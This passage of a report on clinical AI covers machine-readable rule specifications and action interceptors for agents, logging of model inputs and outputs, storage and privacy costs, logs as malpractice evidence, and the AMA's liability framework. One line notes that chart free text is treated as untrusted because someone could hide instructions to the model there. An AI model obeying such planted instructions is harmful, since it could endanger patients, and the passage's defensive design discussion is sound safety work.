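Someone has to write such rules in a form that software can check. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that teams building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) keep redoing this work, each with its own audit format and way of calling in a human. They propose a versioned, machine-readable specification from which software derives the live checks, test criteria and triggers for human review.

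One of their examples is a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a chart and may suggest doses. Its specification includes these rules:

- Every suggested dose must cite at least one source from an approved pharmacology collection.
- Information about one patient must never appear in a session about another.
- Before suggesting a dose, the software must check the patient's allergies and current medicines. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the suggestion and sends the case to a high-priority queue.

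The file names a clinical safety committee as its owner and requires the medical director and the head of information security to approve changes. It also treats free text in the chart as untrusted, because someone could hide instructions to the model there.

A separate program intercepts and checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. It logs each decision to allow or block an action, along with the version of the specification it applied. If the committee later relaxed a rule, a reviewer could still find out which rule applied to a particular patient.

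Dosing suits runtime assurance better than sepsis does. Software can compare a drug with a list of allergies, and withholding a suggestion is often safe because the doctor can consult a pharmacist. But a system can satisfy a rule without being safe. A citation may not support the dose beside it, as the tests of quotes from guidelines found. If nobody has recorded a penicillin allergy, the allergy check passes, much as the range check passed for the average lactate. The rule for blocking a suggestion also doesn't require the system to notify the clinician, who might conclude that the tool had nothing to suggest.

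A short rule would mark the sepsis score as incomplete when someone has ordered a lactate and there is no result. It is much harder to think of every such rule before something goes wrong. Kumar and Jha reasonably expect incidents to lead to revisions, but those revisions can't protect the first patient affected by each gap.

Kumar and Jha have not tested the clinical example in patient care. Their prototype, CARMA, supervises agents that load data into warehouses. They describe its design and progress but report no measured results.

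Vlasiu and Frincu's prototype has a working fallback, but they tested it only on datasets. A language model classifies each child's case 20 times. If the results split 10 to 10, the system uses the result of a simpler model based on a ten-item questionnaire and flags the case for a clinician to review. It also flags cases where more than 30% of the results (at least 7 of 20) differ from the majority. Vlasiu and Frincu call the rule for ties pragmatic and say they have not validated it. Many of the test descriptions came from the questionnaire answers, so the fallback was not an independent second opinion.

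Sepsis deaths in San Diego fell after the introduction of COMPOSER, which included an "indeterminate" label. This is the closest evidence from clinical use, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the alerts.

### Closed systems and changing models

When a tool runs on a vendor's servers, the hospital can log what it sends and what it gets back, but not the steps in between, such as the average that replaced a missing value or the documents a language model looked up. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) compares language models for extracting information from medical text. It lists limited auditability as a weakness of proprietary models, and local control as an advantage of open ones, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The proprietary models tend to be better at complex reasoning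 and at following strict output formats.

Switching to an open model is a costly way to get a log, and for many purposes it is unnecessary because a purchase contract could require the vendor to return the filled-in values with each score.

Vendors can also update a model without telling anyone. Vlasiu and Frincu used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". Such a name points to whichever version the vendor currently offers, so a log that stored only the name would not show that the model had been updated. A hospital can ask for a fixed version where the vendor offers one.

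For a risk score, it can also send a few stored cases through the tool each night. If the tool scored the man's 14:00 data at 38 every night for a month and then at 44, something in the software must have changed. This test is harder with language models, because their answers to the same question may vary even when the software hasn't changed.

The log has to store the full answer as the clinician received it, because a hospital can't count on recreating it later. A sepsis model should return the same score again if someone has kept the data, the model and the code that prepares the inputs. But a language model may phrase its advice differently or change the advice itself, even on settings that remove the deliberate randomness, because tiny rounding differences can alter one word and then everything after it. The vendor may also have withdrawn that version of the model.

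### Delay, storage and privacy

Logging adds almost no delay if the software writes most of the record after showing the output. It should still write a first line before the model runs. If the program then crashes, the unfinished record is evidence that a run started and failed.

Checks that must finish before the output appears delay it. Vlasiu and Frincu's 20 answers took 359 seconds with several running in parallel, and would have taken over 4,800 seconds in sequence. They consider a delay of minutes acceptable for screening before an appointment. That would be too long in Penda's clinics, where the officer needs a response within about three seconds. Running a sepsis model a second time should take far less than three seconds.

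Text needs very little storage. Penda makes about 8,000 model calls a day. If each call took 20 kB (roughly 3,000 words), a log would grow by 160 MB a day, or about 58 GB a year. Ten years of it would fit on a one-terabyte drive.

Audio takes up about 15 times as much space as the text. A ten-minute conversation compressed to 4 kB a second comes to 2.4 MB, so 1,000 visits a day would produce nearly 900 GB a year, which most hospitals can still afford to store. For scans, the log only needs a pointer to the image that the hospital already stores.

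Privacy is a much better reason to keep less. A full log duplicates the most sensitive parts of the chart, and anyone who broke into it would also get the prompts and answers. The log could store pointers to chart entries instead of their values, which reduces copying but works only if the health record keeps old versions. Otherwise, if a nurse later corrected a mistyped temperature, the pointer would lead to the corrected figure instead of the one the model used. The log also records how quickly each nurse closes each warning, and staff may reasonably want limits on who can see that.

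Prompts can leave the hospital. Vlasiu and Frincu's prototype protects the questionnaire data but sends its prompts to an outside company. They acknowledge that this part is less private and suggest running a strong model locally or using a secure service that the institution controls.

The hardest choice is whether to keep audio. Without the recording or a transcript, nobody can check whether an AI scribe left out an allergy the patient mentioned. But a recording also captures family members, remarks about other people, and things the patient would not want kept. A hospital could delete most recordings after a few weeks, once the doctor has signed the note, and keep a small sample for audits with patients' consent, but it would then lose the evidence for most errors discovered later.

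How long to keep other records depends on their purpose. Kumar and Jha give an example that keeps audit records for seven years, which they describe as compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years but sets no general period for medical records. In many US states, patients have two years or more to bring a malpractice claim, and claims on behalf of children can come much later. A hospital that kept logs for only six months, the minimum under European law, could have deleted the record of the missing lactate before the family consulted a lawyer.

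### Logs as evidence in court

In a US malpractice case, the patient's lawyers can normally demand relevant electronic records, and courts can penalise a party that destroys records it had a duty to preserve. The usual question is whether the clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have in the same circumstances. An inference log can help answer that question because it records what was on the screen.

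The log would be a good defence for the nurse at 14:05, because it shows that the software displayed a score of 38 with no warning and no sign that the lactate was missing. It also shows that the software had registered the gap, which makes it uncomfortable evidence for the hospital and the vendor.

Her position would be much worse if the notice had appeared. If the log showed "Lactate pending, sepsis score incomplete" at 14:05 and a click to close it three seconds later, a lawyer could present this as proof that she knew about the problem and ignored it. Ignoring a warning isn't automatically negligent, because the warning may be wrong or another patient may need help more urgently. But she would have to explain a decision she may not remember to people who know the outcome.

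Judging fairly whether a clinician closed a warning too quickly requires more than one line of the log. If she received 60 warnings that shift and one in five was usually correct, closing one quickly looks different from closing the only warning of the day. A hospital that stores each warning should therefore be able to produce the others from the same shift, along with the tool's record of false alarms.

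Recording warnings also gives vendors a reason to warn about everything and leave the clinician to sort it out, if they expect to share the blame when their tool gives no warning. Some hospital alerts already remain in place because staff fear criticism for removing them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it, and a log full of unread warnings would be a good example.

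Contracts can also shift responsibility to doctors. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told them that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. One case does not settle which view will prevail, and states may differ.

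### The American Medical Association's proposal

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms a patient. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when they have little control over how a tool is built and used.

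According to Balonis, physicians would be accountable for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and healthcare organisations for how they choose, install, govern and monitor AI systems. Physician oversight could not make up for weak evidence or poor design. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who covers whose legal losses.

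Bettelheim and Owens report that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who used a tool as intended. The laws would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. The AMA had earlier asked for physicians' liability to be limited and to follow existing legal approaches, so its newer position is much more specific about who else should pay.

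In one of the AMA's examples, which resembles the missing lactate, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. The AMA represents physicians and so has an interest in who is held liable, but its argument is strong. Blaming the clinician for a substitution that only the software recorded would not make the next patient safer, whereas making the vendor or hospital pay might lead one of them to display such substitutions.

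The argument is weaker when the warning was on the screen, because a broad legal shield for using a tool "as intended" could then excuse a physician who had a clear warning and time to act on it. The framework's test of meaningful judgement handles such cases better, provided courts consider both whether the warning was visible and how many warnings the physician had to deal with.

Applying either rule requires evidence of what the physician saw. Bettelheim and Owens do not include a duty to keep inference logs among the measures they list. Without such a duty, a physician who relied on a score like the 38 might have to prove that the screen showed no warning, using records that only the hospital or the vendor could have kept.
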